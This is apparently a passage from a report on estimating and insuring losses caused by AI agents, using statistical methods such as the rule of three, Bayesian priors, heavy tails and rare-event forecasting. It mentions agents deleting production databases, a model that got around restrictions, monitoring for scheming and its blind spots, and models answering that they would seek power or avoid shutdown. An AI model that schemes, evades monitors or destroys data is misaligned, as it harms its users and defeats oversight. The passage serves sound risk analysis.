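Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

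That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits of all other kinds. Only some of these will involve a company that merely uses AI, and fewer still will involve an agent that damaged its user's own systems. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that companies that merely use AI "barely register in the data yet".

This could mean that they have few losses or that their losses don't become public. A company that restores a database overnight has little reason to tell anyone. Insurers may not know either. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Allianz's finding that AI losses often end up under cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers aren't set up to track them. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so it's possible that nobody realises AI contributed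 to a loss. The head of Allianz's AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about hidden losses, but it also sees far more claims than the public does.

Missing reports distort estimates of size as well as frequency, because large losses are more likely to become public. Suppose agents cause 950 losses of $10,000 and 50 losses of $1 million, for an average of $59,500. If 2% of the small losses and 60% of the large ones become public, the public record contains 19 small losses and 30 large ones. Their average is about $616,000, about ten times the true average.

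The same error can occur with legal costs. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) cites a figure from the insurance technology firm Testudo, a median of $4 million in damages for settled AI lawsuits. Most agent failures will never lead to a lawsuit, so a company can't add $4 million to each loss. If 2% of losses led to a $4 million settlement, the average loss would rise by $80,000, but 98% of losses would have no settlement cost.

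Public records can also repeat early reports that turned out to be wrong. The OECD's entry on PocketOS lists "significant data loss", but according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, Railway helped recover the data. In August, almost four months after the recovery, Salangsang's article repeated the claim that the backups were lost. An analyst should look for later reports before recording the cost of any incident.

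Trout and colleagues propose that insurers combine public reports with private data from their customers in a shared incident database. This would help with both problems, especially if insurers recorded the final cost of each incident and included small ones. Past losses may still be a poor guide to future ones, because Trout and colleagues also think the most severe AI incidents are getting worse. They cite the change from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

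### From action logs to expected claims

Xu and colleagues try to avoid the shortage of claims by estimating losses from the agent's own logs. They call their method trace-economic underwriting. Underwriting is the work of assessing and pricing a risk for insurance, and a trace is the record of an agent's actions during one task. The method has four steps:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
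2. It scores the action from 0 upwards for how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
3. It combines the scores for the whole task, giving 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the riskiest ones. A formula converts the result into a probability of failure.
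4. It combines this probability with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance.

The last step is

expected claim = probability of failure × attribution × share the insurer pays × average insured loss

The attribution discount lowers the estimate for losses that would be hard to trace to the agent. The insured loss is the part above the deductible, up to the policy's limit.

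In one example, an agent takes ten actions to fix a fault in how a program reads dates and then change a production database. Eight actions only read, test or check something and score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.081, and the database change scores 0.621. The combined score is 0.290, which the formula converts to a 22.1% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

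The method rightly takes into account the value of the assets at risk, which averages $2,000 for a customer whose agent only looks things up and $250,000 for one whose agent handles finances.

However, the probabilities cannot be used as they are. The formula gives a 4.7% chance of failure even when the agent has done nothing risky. The database agent does 20,000 runs a year with write access, so this would mean about 950 failures a year. Not all failures cause losses, but the company has had no losses in 10,000 such runs. Xu and colleagues say that users must adjust the formula to their own field, which requires records of past failures.

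The main result comes from a simulated set of 25,000 tasks. The average pricing error was $17,700 when an insurer charged one price for each AI product, and $569 with the new method. Both errors are measured against an expected loss that the simulator calculated. The simulator chose a probability of failure for each task, then generated the agent's risk scores from that probability with some random noise, so the scores the method used already contained most of the answer. The result shows that a single price is a bad idea when customers differ greatly, but it doesn't show that the method would come within $569 of a real claim.

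Xu and colleagues' scores did less well on real logs, when they were used to pick out the failures among 5,000 coding sessions. The model had a 63.7% chance of ranking a failed session above a successful one, and the combined risk score alone had a 54.8% chance, where guessing would give 50%. These were failures to complete a coding task, and most would cost little.

Xu and colleagues also had experts audit the labels on 300 real traces, and a second expert accepted 295 unchanged. This is good evidence that the rules produce labels a specialist finds reasonable, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because the expert saw the suggested labels before judging them and may have anchored on them. Nobody compared the labels with the cost of an actual loss, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit confirms "label validity, but not magnitude".

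Labels that come from fixed rules can't reveal an error in those rules. For example, Xu and colleagues cite the PocketOS deletion as fully irreversible, with the highest possible score of 1. But the data turned out to be restorable, and a restorable deletion scores 0.7 on their scale. Only the history of the incident could show that the data was restorable, because the log would contain the same delete command either way.

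A company can still use the method to decide which runs to examine first and to list the assumptions behind each estimate. It needs to base the loss amounts on its own costs until there are real claims to compare the estimates with.

### Fitting a distribution for the database agent

The hypothetical company can now estimate the cost of losing its production database. It loses $5,000 in profit for each hour offline. Its experts describe three cases:

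| Part | Restored in 2 hours | Restored in 20 hours | Backups lost, 120 hours offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and recovery | $8,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Interruption | $10,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Payments made in error | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Legal and regulatory cost | $0 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Lost business | $2,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |

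The case totals give a 90% interval of $20,000 to $2 million. Adding up the costs within each case makes sense here because a slow restore raises almost every part of the cost. If the parts varied independently, they would rarely all be high at once, so adding up their high ends would overstate the high end of the total.

A simulation needs a full distribution, and the usual choice is the lognormal. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This suits costs because they can't be negative and often come from multiplying several uncertain factors, such as the hours offline and the cost per hour. The two ends of the interval are enough to calculate it:

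μ = (ln 20,000 + ln 2,000,000) ÷ 2 = 12.21

σ = (ln 2,000,000 − ln 20,000) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 1.40

median = e^μ = $200,000

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ $533,000

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

The mean is more than two and a half times the median because the distribution is symmetrical in ratios but not in dollars. A loss of one-tenth the median is as likely as a loss of ten times the median, but the first is only $180,000 below the median while the second is $1.8 million above it, which pulls the average up. About 76% of losses are smaller than the mean. The largest 5% average $4.3 million and make up 40% of the mean, while the smaller half of all losses makes up only 8%.

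The company needs the mean to calculate its expected annual loss. Using the median would understate the loss by more than 60%, and using the midpoint of the interval, $1.01 million, would nearly double it. The median is still the better answer to a director who asks what a typical incident would cost.

The mean depends mostly on the upper end of the interval, so the experts should spend most of their time there:

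| 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $2 million | $200,000 | $533,000 |
| $10,000 to $2 million | $141,000 | $517,000 |
| $20,000 to $4 million | $283,000 | $1,035,000 |

Halving the lower end hardly changes the mean, but doubling the upper end almost doubles it. Losses above $2 million also affect the mean a great deal, although their size comes from the shape of the curve, not from the experts' estimates. If the company could not lose more than $2 million, the mean would fall to about $418,000.

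A lognormal can always be fitted exactly to two numbers, so the fit is no evidence that the shape is right. The experts can test the shape by estimating the median before they see the calculated one. In this example, their middle case agrees with the curve. If they had put the median at $60,000, the lognormal would describe their beliefs poorly.

That might happen because there are two kinds of deletion, one where the backups survive and one where they don't. Suppose the backups survive in 90% of deletions, with an average loss of $60,000, and the average loss in the other 10% is $2.5 million. The overall mean is then $304,000. Halving the chance of losing the backups would lower the mean to $182,000, and the company could compare that saving with the price of storing a copy that the agent's credentials can't access. With a single lognormal, the analyst would have to guess how much the copy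 changes the whole curve.

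## Losses that have not yet been observed

The hypothetical company has now estimated what a deleted production database would cost, but it has never lost one. Six months without a loss make a high rate implausible, though the rate may still be above zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the record.

### The rule of three

If every run has the same probability p of causing a loss, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row cause no loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

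(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

The database agent completed 10,000 runs with write access and caused no losses, so p, the probability of a loss per run, could be as high as 0.03%. At 20,000 such runs a year, that would mean up to six losses a year. We used this same limit earlier to cap the estimate from test scores.

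Six a year is an upper bound, not a best guess. The true rate could be a hundred times lower, but the company can't show that from its own record. To bring the bound down to one loss in 20 years, it would need 60 years without a loss. Testers have the same problem with very reliable models. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of 99.9% reliability and 300,000 to support 99.999%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of runs needed for tight bounds on such rare failures as prohibitively large.

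The company also has to leave out runs that had no write access. If it counted all 100,000 runs from the six months, p would be at most 0.003%, and at 200,000 runs a year the bound would still be six losses a year. The mistake would matter if the company wanted to give every run write access, because the correct bound would then rise to 60 losses a year while the wrong one would stay at six.

### OpenAI's months without a top-level alert

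IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a much larger clean record. OpenAI's monitor raised no top-level alerts in tens of millions of runs over five months. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious misbehaviour, such as coherent scheming. If we assume 10 million runs, the upper bound on the rate is one such event in 3.3 million runs.

That is a very low rate per run, but OpenAI has a great many runs. Five months without an event are consistent with up to three events in the next five months, or about seven a year if use stays the same, compared with the database company's bound of six a year. A large user therefore gets a tighter bound than a small one on the rate per run, but not on its yearly total.

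Even this bound assumes that the monitor would have caught every event. If it catches only some of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × catch rate)

With a catch rate of one half, the bound is one event in 1.7 million runs, and with a catch rate of one in ten it is one in 333,000. If the monitor can't recognise some kind of scheming, a lack of alerts puts no limit on how often that kind occurs. OpenAI said that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. Runs that nobody monitors don't count towards n, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's coverage was incomplete.

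Dependence between runs also weakens the bound. If a faulty update made ten runs delete data before anybody stopped them, the company would suffer ten losses from one cause. Its half-year without losses then limits such causes to six a year, which could mean 60 losses a year.

A clean record is also evidence mainly about the model that produced it. If the database company changed models two months ago, only the last two months count, and the bound rises from six losses a year to 18. The older runs are still some evidence if the two models behave alike, but they may behave differently. OpenAI paused internal use of a newer model, built to work for long periods, after incidents in which it got around restrictions.

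### Combining a clean record with a prior

A simulation needs a full distribution for the loss rate, but the rule of three gives only an upper bound. Bayesian updating produces the full distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about the rate before looking at the record, and then adjusts it to fit the record.

For counts of events, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) is roughly what an analyst would believe after seeing a losses in b years, and its mean is a ÷ b. If the company then observes k losses in t years, the updated distribution is

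Gamma(a + k, b + t), with mean (a + k) ÷ (b + t)

For the database agent, k is 0 and t is 0.5.

An analyst who wants to add as little information as possible might use the Jeffreys prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), which gives the same answer whether the analyst works in losses per year or years per loss. If the company's human administrators destroyed one database in the two years before the agent took over the work, an analyst who knows this might instead start from Gamma(1, 2).

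| Prior | Mean before the record (losses a year) | Mean after half a year without a loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Gamma(1, 0) | None | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(0.5, 0) | None | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Gamma(1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gamma(1, 20) | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.15 |

The flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives the same upper limit as the rule of three. The last row is for an analyst who already believed that a loss would happen about once in 20 years. Half a year of data changes that estimate almost not at all.

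All four analysts use the same record, but the highest mean is 41 times the lowest. A director who sees only "0.049 losses a year" might think the figure came from the agent's performance, when nearly all of it came from the analyst's prior. The analyst should therefore report the prior, the reasons for it, and the result under at least one other reasonable prior.

The choice of prior would still matter after a loss. If the company had lost one database in the half-year, the Jeffreys prior would give a mean of three losses a year and Gamma(1, 2) would give 0.8. After five years without a loss, the two means would be close, at 0.10 and 0.14, but by then the company would probably have replaced the agent several times.

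The company can also easily count the clean record twice. An engineer who says "about once every two years, since nothing has gone wrong so far" has already taken the six months into account. The company should ask its experts for their prior before showing them the record, or use their answer without updating it.

### Forecasts from the riskiest test queries

The methods so far treat all clean runs alike, although some probably came much closer to a loss than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures that no test has produced. Its basic measure is the elicitation probability, the probability that a model shows a certain behaviour in response to a particular query. A query that the model handles safely 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

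The forecast takes four steps:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to the rarer queries that will turn up in larger use.

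Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest query has a probability of 1%. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity reduces −ln p by the same proportion, here a third.

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
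| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

If users send 100,000 queries, the riskiest one will have about a one in eight chance of causing the behaviour, although no query in the test had more than a one in 100 chance.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. This margin is wide, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but the alternative is often a test with no failures and no forecast.

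Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. A curve that fits ordinary cases well can be badly wrong about extreme ones, which is also a reason to be careful with the lognormal used for the cost of a deleted database.

In their experiment closest to agent use, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The model answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy important information elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But choosing an answer is quite different from acting with real tools, and they caution that the answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

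The method assumes that queries in later use come from the same distribution as the test queries, but in practice attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from a test of 1,000 queries to a service that handles a billion would require a factor of a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on messages from real users that were marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast can fail because the highest scores don't follow a straight line, or because the test includes no queries of the kind that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts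 will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model must not reveal a password and a grid with rare traps. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement for one small model was a factor of about three. This could help a company that trains its own models, but not one that rents a model from a provider.

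The database company could replay 1,000 of its past runs many times each and extrapolate to the 20,000 runs with write access in a year, a factor of 20, which is well within the range Jones and colleagues tested. However, if a run causes no destructive command in 100 replays, the probability that it causes one could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Even 100,000 replays, 100 for each run, would therefore measure the less risky runs poorly. And if the agent has never moved a database to a new host, replaying its past runs won't show how it would behave during a move.

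### Making a model fail more often on purpose

Rare failures are easier to count if researchers first make them common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with a statistical technique called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version of it, collect that version's harmful outputs, and give each one a weight:

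weight = probability of the output from the original model ÷ probability of it from the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to a query one time in 10,000, and the unsafe version does so one time in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would probably give no harmful answers, while the unsafe version would give about 50. If each of those 50 had a weight of 0.001, the estimated rate for the original model would be 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

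One study found that harmless-looking rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So even if a company precisely measures the rate of harmful answers for one wording, it still doesn't know the rate across all the ways its staff might phrase the task.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) present a method that changes a model's weights and can estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They had agents in mind, and give the deletion of a production database as an example of a rare event. In one set of tests on a small model, 95% of the estimates for the rarest group of events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. But they tested the method on two small text models producing particular kinds of text, not on agents using tools, and the estimates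 apply to a fixed input.

Such methods can also miss some kinds of failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method, and a comment on the paper gives the example of a model that could insult a user with either of two words. If the unsafe version has learned only one of them, the researchers will see that insult more often but not the other, and their estimate will be too low. Similarly, an unsafe version of the database agent might learn to delete tables with one command but never learn to overwrite them with bad data, even though overwriting them would be just as costly.

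A provider could run these tests on its own models, since it has access to their weights and output probabilities. A company that only rents a model usually can't, so it would have to ask the provider for the results and adjust them for its own prompts, tools and controls.

### Heavy tails

The size of the largest losses is at least as uncertain as how often losses happen. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but still frequent enough to make up most of the total.

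Losses from cyberattacks seem to be heavy-tailed. The projected cost of the Change Healthcare attack, for example, was about 470 times IBM's figure for the average data breach, though a few famous cases can't establish the shape of a distribution. Trout and colleagues expect losses from AI agents to be heavy-tailed too, because so many companies depend on the same few suppliers. Their argument seems strong, although it is based on the structure of the market and not on measured losses.

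For the database agent, the experts' 90% interval of $20,000 to $2 million leaves the shape of the tail open. An analyst could keep the lognormal below $2 million and use a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, above it:

probability that a loss exceeds x = 0.05 × (2,000,000 ÷ x)^1.2

With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the amount always divides the probability by 2.3. Under the lognormal, going from $2 million to $4 million divides it by about three, and going from $50 million to $100 million divides it by about nine.

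| Loss greater than | Lognormal | Pareto tail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| $10 million | 1 in 380 | 1 in 140 | 2.8 |
| $50 million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 950 | 26 |
| $200 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |

The median and the 90% interval are the same in both cases. But with the Pareto tail, a loss above $50 million is about 26 times as likely, and the average loss rises from $533,000 to $918,000. The worst 5% of losses make up about 65% of that average, up from 40%.

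The exponent is an assumption, and the average loss depends heavily on it. An exponent of 1.5 gives an average of $618,000, and 1.1 gives $1.4 million. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. A company with limited assets can't have an infinite average loss, so the analyst has to cut off the curve somewhere, and the average then depends on where. The company's own records won't be enough to determine the exponent, because even with 20 losses there would be a 36% chance that none exceeded $2 million.

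An analyst can at least calculate the result with both tails. If both results lead to the same decision, the shape of the tail doesn't matter for it.

### Shared causes across many agents

Insurers deal with uncertain losses by covering many customers. If the losses are independent, high and low losses mostly cancel out, and the average loss per customer becomes predictable. A company with hundreds of agents can't rely on the same effect, because a shared cause, such as a defective model update, can affect many agents at once.

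Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance that remains. Suppose that in any year there is a probability q of a shared fault. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average loss per agent doesn't fall to zero but approaches

q × (1 − q) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)²

Take q to be 2%, with an average loss per agent of $10,000 in an ordinary year and $500,000 in a year with the fault. The square root of the remaining variance, which is the standard deviation, is then $68,600. If individual losses also vary independently around those averages, with a standard deviation of $100,000, the results are as follows:

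| Number of agents | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared fault | With a 2% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $121,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $69,300 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $68,600 |

Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 makes the average loss per agent ten times as predictable if the agents have no shared fault, but hardly more predictable if they do. An insurer of 10,000 agents with a shared fault would pay about $100 million in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. If it charged the long-run average of $19,800 per agent, it would collect $198 million a year.

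Past claims would give little warning of a shared fault. If such a fault has a 2% chance of occurring each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. By then the insurer might have 100,000 agent-years of data, but only ten observations of whether a shared fault occurred. Ten years without one are consistent with an annual probability as high as 26%.

Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect thousands of insured companies. If the three had equal shares, each would supply over a quarter of deployments.

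However, a provider's market share doesn't measure how correlated its customers' losses would be. Two customers may use different versions of the provider's model, and a defect that makes agents delete files too readily will do little harm where agents can only read them. The share is best understood as a rough ceiling on how much of the market a single provider's fault could reach, and the harm within that portion depends on permissions and controls. A fault in a popular agent product, or in a cloud host that several model providers use, can also cause losses at many organisations.

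A company can't assume that insurance will cover this kind of loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that they can't currently insure, such as losses from failures of upstream model providers. A policy with this exclusion would cover isolated mistakes by the company's agents, but the company would have to pay for losses from a shared fault.

### Stress scenarios

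When nobody can confidently estimate an event's probability, a company can still work out what the event would cost and whether it could pay. A stress scenario describes one severe event in detail and follows its consequences. Trout and colleagues want insurers, risk modellers and regulators to develop such scenarios for AI, including failures at a single supplier and failures that emerge when many agents interact. The Bank of England is considering stress tests of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to an October 2026 headline in Claims Journal.

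For the database company, the scenario might be a model update that makes its agents delete data over a weekend. In this example, the company has six production databases. Each takes 20 hours to restore and costs the company $5,000 in lost profit for every hour it is offline. If the agents deleted one database a month for six months, the interruption would cost 6 × 20 × $5,000, or $600,000. If they deleted all six at once and the company had one team to restore them in turn, the databases would be offline for 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 hours, a total of 420 hours, which would cost $2.1 million.

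A simulation that drew six independent losses would leave out the extra cost caused by the queue for one team. Working through a scenario also raises practical questions, such as whether the staff rely on the same agent to make the repairs.

The main weakness of a scenario is that it has no frequency. A board can't compare a $2.1 million scenario with a $50,000 control unless it has some idea whether the event would happen once in five years or once in 500. People also choose scenarios they can imagine, usually ones that resemble the last well-known disaster. To help counter this, the company can take the smallest loss that would ruin it, say $10 million, and ask its engineers to find every way an agent could cause it.

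A rough range for the probability is better than none. The company could ask its experts how often they expect a faulty update to reach all its agents. It could then report the range of their answers next to the scenario's cost, without multiplying the two into a single figure.

### Limiting a tail instead of pricing it

Xu and colleagues propose a premium that consists of the expected loss, a margin, and a charge proportional to the average of the worst 5% of losses. For a deleted database, that average is $4.3 million with the lognormal and $12 million with the Pareto tail. The charge would nearly triple because of an assumption that neither the insurer nor the company can check.

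The company would not need to know the exponent if it could ensure that no deletion cost more than $2 million. The average loss would then be $418,000 under either distribution, since they differ only above that amount. The company could move towards such a limit by keeping backups that no agent can reach, giving each agent credentials for only one database, and delaying permanent deletion for a few days. To limit shared faults, it could try each model update on 5% of runs before using it for the rest.

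Insurance only moves a loss from one company to another, whereas a control can prevent it. On 1,000 real coding sessions, Xu and colleagues used their risk scores to decide when to review an action or run it in an isolated environment. This reduced the average of the worst 5% of modelled losses by 72%. Because the losses came from the researchers' own cost model, the figure is evidence that well-chosen controls can reduce the largest losses, but it is not a forecast of how much a particular company would save.

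The company can compare the cost of a limit with the ordinary losses the limit would prevent. For very large losses, that comparison depends on the same unknown tail, and a company that could be ruined has good reason to pay more for the limit than it expects to save.

The limit also has to hold when something goes wrong, and PocketOS's own backups failed to do so. If a $2 million limit had a 1% chance of failing, whatever the size of the loss, about one deletion in 95,000 would still cost more than $50 million. The faults that cause the largest losses are probably also the most likely to break the limit, so losses above $50 million would be more frequent than that.

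No technical control can firmly limit a court award or the number of customers who leave. The company has to hold money against those losses or insure them, and insurance may become unavailable when the company needs it most. Trout and colleagues note that the market for terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which delayed major construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened. They think private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the insurance for anything much larger.

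## Combining the estimates, deciding, and checking the result

The hypothetical company now has two distributions for its database agent. One describes how often the agent might destroy a production database, and the other describes what each loss would cost. A simulation combines them into an estimate of the company's yearly losses.

### The combined simulation

Each simulated year takes four steps:

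1. Draw a loss rate from Gamma(1, 2.5), which is the Gamma(1, 2) prior updated with half a year without a loss. Most software asks for a shape and a scale, which here are 1 and 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.
2. Draw the number of losses from a Poisson distribution with that rate.
3. Draw the cost of each loss from the lognormal distribution with μ = 12.21 and σ = 1.40.
4. Add up the costs.

This is shorter than the full FAIR procedure because the experts' cost figures already include lawsuits and lost customers. Drawing secondary losses separately would count them twice. For the Jeffreys prior, the shape is 0.5 and the scale is 2.

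Two of the results don't need a simulation. The mean annual loss is the mean rate times the mean cost, or 0.4 × $533,000 = $213,000. If the updated distribution is Gamma(a, b), the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − (b ÷ (b + 1))ᵃ.

| | Gamma(1, 2) prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annual loss | $213,000 | $533,000 |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 29% | 42% |
| Chance of more than $100,000 | 22% | 36% |
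| Chance of more than $1 million | 6% | 14% |
| Chance of more than $5 million | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance of more than $10 million | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last five rows are points on the loss exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that the year's loss is greater than each amount. With the Gamma(1, 2) prior, the curve starts at 29%, because 71% of years have no loss. Ten thousand simulated years would include only about a dozen with losses above $10 million, so an analyst who cares about that end of the curve should simulate a million years.

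The loss rate determines where the curve starts, but the far end also depends on the shape of the cost distribution. With the Pareto tail described earlier, the chance of any loss is still 29%, but the chance of losing more than $10 million rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the mean rises to $367,000.

Drawing a new rate for each simulated year also matters, because the true rate could be much higher than 0.4. The chance of three or more losses in a year is 2.3% with this method, but would be 0.8% if the analyst fixed the rate at 0.4.

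### Counting the same evidence twice

The simulation uses the prior and the production record, but not the canary hits or the test failures. Both may come from the same tendency, such as trying any credential the agent finds, so raising the rate once for each could count that tendency twice.

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is a type that often destroys databases, and that two signals, canary hits and test failures, are each five times as likely from such an agent as from other agents. Treating the signals as independent raises the probability to 86%. If the test failures only confirm a habit that the canary hits already revealed, the right figure is 56%.

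An analyst can also count the production record twice by basing the prior on the limit of six losses a year, because that limit came from the same six months of production.

The canary hits are more useful as a check on the result. The comparison with the monitor suggested about 40 misbehaving runs a year, of which about four would have write access. For those four to cause 0.4 losses a year, one in ten would have to end in a deletion that nothing stopped. If the engineers think one in ten is far too high, either the estimate of 0.4 is too high or most of the risk comes from runs that never touch a canary.

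### Whether to buy a control

Suppose the company can buy an approval system that halves the frequency of losses and costs $80,000 a year, including the time that employees spend on approvals. On average it saves

0.5 × loss rate × $533,000

which equals $80,000 at a rate of 0.3 losses a year.

| Prior | Mean rate after the record | Average saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1.0 | $266,000 | $186,000 |
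| Gamma(1, 2) | 0.4 | $107,000 | $27,000 |
| Gamma(1, 20) | 0.049 | $13,000 | −$67,000 |

The shape of the tail matters less for this decision. The break-even rate is 0.17 with the Pareto tail and 0.38 if no loss can exceed $2 million, so a company that believes the rate is 0.4 should buy the control either way. But a director who believes a loss happens once in 20 years should vote against it, and six months of records can't settle that disagreement.

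The claim that the control halves the frequency is also an estimate. At a rate of 0.4, the control has to prevent at least 38% of losses to pay for itself.

### What more testing is worth

With the Gamma(1, 2) prior, there is a 53% chance that the true rate is below 0.3, in which case the control costs more than it saves. The company should still buy it, because the savings if the rate is high outweigh the waste if it is low.

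If the company knew the true rate, it would buy the control only when the rate was above 0.3, and its average gain would rise from $26,600 to $50,300 a year. The difference, about $24,000, is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most any test could be worth for this one-year decision. A test that was right 80% of the time about whether the rate was above 0.3 would be worth about $9,000, and one that was right 90% of the time would be worth about $16,000. If each test cost $10,000, only the more accurate one would be worth buying.

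Waiting another half-year for more records would be worth nothing here, because the company would buy the control whether or not a loss occurred. A half-year without a loss would lower the mean rate to 0.33, and a loss would raise it to 0.67. It would take about ten more months without a loss to change the decision.

Linford calls an estimate usefully precise if more precision would not improve or change the decision. The value of more testing also grows with the money at stake. If ten agents shared the same unknown rate and each needed its own $80,000 control, perfect information would be worth ten times as much.

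The calculation depends on the analyst's beliefs, so an overconfident analyst will undervalue testing. For an analyst whose prior is Gamma(1, 20), perfect information is worth less than $30. A company should repeat the calculation with a wider prior before deciding that testing isn't worth the money.

### When one loss could ruin the company

An average is a good guide when a company can absorb the bad years and benefit from the good ones. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt the company, there will be no later years to offset it. Linford says analysts should consider the difference between capacity for loss and tolerance for loss. Capacity is how much a company could lose and survive, and tolerance is how much its leaders are willing to lose.

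Suppose the directors have $80,000 a year for one control, and can either halve the frequency of losses or cap each loss at $2 million.

| | Average yearly saving | Chance of losing more than $10 million in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No control | None | About 1 in 900 |
| Half as many losses | $107,000 | About 1 in 1,800 |
| No loss above $2 million | $46,000 | Less than 1 in a million |

If the directors go by the mean, they should halve the frequency, because the limit costs more than it saves. But a company that could not survive a $10 million loss could reasonably choose the limit. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the limit never fails.

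### Checking the estimate

If the true rate is 0.4 losses a year, the chance of no losses in t years is e^(−0.4t). This falls to 5% after about 7.5 years, so the company would need that long without a loss to reject the estimate at the 95% level, far longer than it will keep the agent. The company can detect a serious underestimate sooner. If it had estimated 0.05 losses a year, the chance of a loss in the first year would be only 5% under that estimate.

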